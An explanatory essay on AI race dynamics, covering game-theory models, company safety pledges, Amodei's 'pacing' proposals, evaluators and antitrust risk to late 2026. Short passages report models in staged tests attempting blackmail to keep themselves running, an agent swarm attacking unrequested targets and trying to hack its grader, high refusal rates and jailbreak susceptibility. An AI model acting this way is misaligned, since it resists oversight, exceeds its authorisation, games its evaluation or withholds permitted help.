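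Katja Grace, who also studies the risks of AI, makes the point with a series of games. In a plain arms race, each side loses 1 by building weapons, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other, so both build. Now suppose that if one or both sides build, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and each side loses 10. A side then gets 0 if both hold back, −10 if only it holds back, −1 if only it builds, and −6 if both build (a, b, c and d in the paper's payoff table). This is a Stag Hunt with a demanding trust threshold, since holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 80% likely to do the same.

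With the same numbers, the type of game depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of destruction is below 45%, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 90%, each side does better by not building, whatever the other side does. Grace stresses that her numbers are invented. She concludes that people who assume an arms race haven't shown that they are in one.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, reached a similar view in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense for the country if its rival is rushing, but may not if the rival is holding back.

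Whether restraint is better for a country than rushing depends on how much it minds losing. Suppose a world led by the country itself is worth 1 to it, and a world led by its rival is worth v. If mutual restraint leads to something halfway between, restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, while rushing alone is worth 0.5. Restraint is then better if v is above about 0.11. This v is equal to 1 − e, where e is the enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*. Grace and Shah are right that a shared disaster gives everyone a reason for care, but that 2013 model already includes this reason. Its teams race because losing to a rival is also very bad for them. A company that would go bankrupt whether there was a disaster or a rival won has a high e, even if the people who work there do not.

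Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern in firms that care only about profit. Such firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, and in between either outcome can last. If racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, pacing is more profitable for the two together only if the effective risk of disaster is above 5% a year. Below that, racing isn't a collective action problem for the firms, though it may be a serious problem for everyone else.

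The objection from self-interest also applies only to disasters that hurt the developer, not to biased software or fake news, which harm other people.

If the game is a Stag Hunt, talk of a race affects what companies do, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma it would make no difference. A company that keeps hearing that its rivals will defect comes to think their cooperation less likely, and once its estimate falls below the trust threshold, it defects too. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), assessed the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, and explored ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the American security think tank CNAS, argued that the "arms race" story is mistaken and creates new risks.

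### Payoffs or beliefs?

The dispute is over whether companies underinvest in safety because of their incentives or because they underestimate the risk. Askell and colleagues focus on incentives but allow for both explanations. Correcting false beliefs is the first of their four strategies, and they accept that a situation can look like a collective action problem even when cooperating is in each party's own interest.

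Carlsmith explains why false beliefs can be worse than either game. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever its rivals do, and it won't want an agreement to slow down even if everyone else signs. This suggests testing the diagnosis by how a company responds to an enforced rule that binds all its rivals equally. A company trapped by its payoffs should welcome the rule, while one that underrates the risk should oppose it or support it only in public. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, likewise found in a model that cooperation is more likely when the perceived risk of failure is high, groups are small, and cooperating requires little sacrifice.

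Records of release decisions would help more. If a company's staff thought a system was dangerous and managers released it because a competitor was about to launch, the problem was the payoffs. If the staff sincerely but wrongly thought it was safe, the problem was their beliefs. Researchers could also look at when companies change how long they test. Shorter testing after a rival's launch, with no new information about risk, points to payoffs, while longer testing after an alarming result, with the competition unchanged, shows that beliefs matter.

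Even this evidence could mislead, because the two causes are not independent. People who stand to gain from a quick release have a motive to believe that it is safe. So a company's low estimate of the risk may be sincere and still result from the race.

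## Can companies fix it themselves? The dispute over the remedy

Askell and colleagues thought AI companies could do a good deal by themselves to get out of the race. The companies' actions since then test that view, though there is no evidence that the paper prompted them. By December 2026, the companies had tested each other's models, loosened some of their own promises, called for a slowdown, and been sued over that call.

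### Cooperation by choice

A company that promises to be careful still has to convince its rivals. Brundage and dozens of co-authors, including Hadfield and Clark, addressed this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They argued that published principles prove little because outsiders can't tell whether a company follows them. They recommended ways of making claims about safety checkable, including outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, a shared record of accidents and accurate measurement of the computing power a project uses. In the payoff table of the 2019 paper, these measures mainly raise p, the probability that a rival will cooperate. They reduce the reward for cheating only if a bad audit harms the company.

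The companies' standing body for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for members to share information. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, so its results are hard to judge.

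In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more directly. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic judged o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help simulated users with harmful tasks, such as making drugs or biological weapons. In staged scenarios, every model it studied, including its own, sometimes tried blackmail to keep itself running.

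OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but were easier to jailbreak, or trick into breaking their rules, than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to draw out false answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong.

These results are candid for two companies that compete for the same customers, but the exercise required little of them. Felstead points out that they tested only models that were already public, so a bad result could embarrass a company but not hold back a release.

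### The race to the top

Anthropic has long had a different answer, which requires no agreement between rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says the company aims to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

Amodei explains the mechanism in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. In the terms of the 2019 paper, this pressure makes it less costly, and perhaps profitable, to be the only careful company.

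The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious stake in it. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that having a careful company in the lead speeds up everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to superintelligence and one to higher standards, and drawing others into both. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers the standards at Anthropic's "top" badly inadequate.

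By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought the race to the top was enough. He gave two reasons in the first essay, published on 12 September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

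He therefore proposed pacing. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get access like an employee's, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents | Each company; Anthropic committed itself at once |
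| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress | The industry, with government support |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways of checking compliance | Governments |

Only the first step binds Anthropic alone. It lets others verify a later limit on how fast the company can go, much as Brundage and his co-authors had recommended in 2020, but it doesn't set that limit.

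The replies came the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Within days, a rival had promised to copy a safety measure, which is what the race to the top is supposed to produce, although making the promise is easier than carrying it out.

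Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing an industry standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that safety partnerships with the other two had been running for several weeks. He compared them to the way rival aviation companies work together on safety, as Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

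Agreeing on speed is harder. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that pausing alone would only change who was in front. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes both statements alongside the 2019 paper's definition of a collective action problem. If the statements are sincere, Anthropic believes it is in a Stag Hunt, the game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. But a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have reason to say the same thing, and it is hard to tell which game a company thinks it is in until someone can check who has slowed down.

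### Promises that depend on rivals

Sceptics say that a voluntary promise lasts until a rival makes it expensive. Two changes to company policy support them.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles severe risks. A new clause allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that before making any adjustment, it would confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

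Anthropic's change was larger. In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional promise and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

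Neither revision shows that a company has weakened its safeguards. Anthropic's argument may also be right, since a lone pause can fail for the reason the company gives. But both companies now make part of their caution depend on what rivals do, which is how one company's cut to its safeguards would spread to the others. OpenAI's clause at least sets a floor and requires the company to say publicly what it is doing.

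Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, makes the wider case against self-regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

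He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the company's engineers, they will end up applying for jobs there, and if they earn as much, the company's investors will probably be funding them. He compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. This is a strong objection to evaluators who work at a company's discretion. It recalls the difference between the nuclear industry's inspectors, who are backed by a regulator, and the chemical industry's programme, which has no sanctions.

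Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is weaker. In the first essay, Amodei had already called on governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators. In Part 2, published on 30 November, he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed protecting compliant companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical, agreed with him on both points.

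OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements for the few companies building the most capable systems. He also endorsed four California bills, and wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of the state measures it now backed. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. If he is right, OpenAI's position changed because its beliefs about risk did. A theory based only on competitive pressure would not predict that, although supporting a bill is much easier for a company than complying with it.

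The trouble with relying on the state is that it may be unwilling to regulate. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). Amodei notes that the White House later backed embedded evaluators in an accord on superintelligence, but this was only a recommendation, without the force that Karpf thinks makes bank supervision work.

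### A safety pact or a cartel?

If the companies agreed to slow down and kept their word, American antitrust law might treat them as a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are usually illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without weighing benefits against harm.

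Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models until the problem is under control. The legal risk depends on what makes them pause:

| Version | What makes companies pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
| --- | --- | --- |
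| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the companies | Considerable; possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells everyone when to pause | Real, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law | None |

This is a difficulty for anyone who wants companies to solve the problem themselves. Felstead observes that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. Even OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a safer project and start helping it might be illegal to carry out, because the other project would presumably have to agree.

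Safety is not a reliable defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on outsiders, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing that in court with triple damages at stake.

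Amodei anticipated the problem and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). A "moat" in business is whatever keeps competitors out.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had objected three days after Amodei's essay. He stressed that he was giving his personal opinion, and said that companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells". Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he saw the regulations as barriers that would protect established companies from challengers.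 Hanley and Rao (2026), who would like different leadership in Washington, are also suspicious, and call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The critics can point to Amodei's essay, where he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Cooperation has the same attraction in the 2019 paper, since a company gives up less if its rivals slow down too, but a cartel also offers its members this benefit. The charge of shutting out newcomers is less convincing where the proposed rules apply only to the largest developers, as OpenAI's do. If the leaders slowed down, smaller companies could catch up more easily, unless the rules also held them back.

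A lawsuit followed on 18 September. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made an illegal deal, mostly on 12 September, to slow down, and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. The Associated Press notes that they don't object to companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that private agreements between profit-making companies shouldn't control AI safety, which is close to Karpf's view.

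*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. This evidence looks weak because the executives endorsed a direction but set no limit, date or penalty in those statements. Felstead also notes that courts have declined to treat tacit coordination as an agreement. The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can bring antitrust cases, so a promise of leniency from federal agencies would not remove the risk of a lawsuit.

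### What companies can already do

Much of the cooperation that Askell and colleagues recommended doesn't involve slowing down. Felstead lists joint testing, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, exchanging safety methods, sharing computing power for safety work and setting technical standards. A court would normally judge such projects under the rule of reason, as long as they didn't become a way to fix prices, divide customers or pass on commercial secrets. He cites the 2019 paper for the idea that competition may distort spending on safety, and argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust law can deter useful work. The FTC and the Justice Department had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into guidance on the subject.

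Others think companies already have plenty of room to cooperate. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller writes that existing law allows more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Several suggested that companies describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt only the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson writes that it was reportedly added to a defence bill.

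Altman was therefore probably right that OpenAI could begin safety work with its rivals without an exemption, and Amodei was right that an agreement on speed might need one. The companies have legal room for less demanding forms of cooperation, but to slow down together they need either an exemption or a law that orders all of them to do so.

### From the pledge to December

On the night Amodei's first essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would prove they wanted regulations that suited them or were playing election politics.

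Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks later. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, gave it a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score was above the earlier trend of about 14 points a year, a rate at which a five-point gain would take about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it by 17 November.

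These releases don't by themselves show that the pledge failed. Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast. The companies hadn't agreed on a limit that Anthropic could have broken, and the model's release date is weak evidence of when the company did most of the work on it. But the index didn't show a slowdown either.

The first limits on speed came with Part 2. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that improves the capabilities of future models. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is at least six weeks,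 from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extreme capabilities, in which case six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. Parekh notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore waiting alone for about a fifth of the time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. This is how a company would behave if it feared being the only careful one, or if it wanted credit for a small sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so the cost doesn't seem to have alarmed investors.

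Any stricter limit would need a measure of speed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which the company published on 4 December, that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders usually estimated. Regulators can count chips and measure electricity use, but a better algorithm is easy to hide. A company could therefore keep accelerating under a cap on computing power alone, and its rivals would have to test its models or trust its evaluators to find out whether it was doing so.
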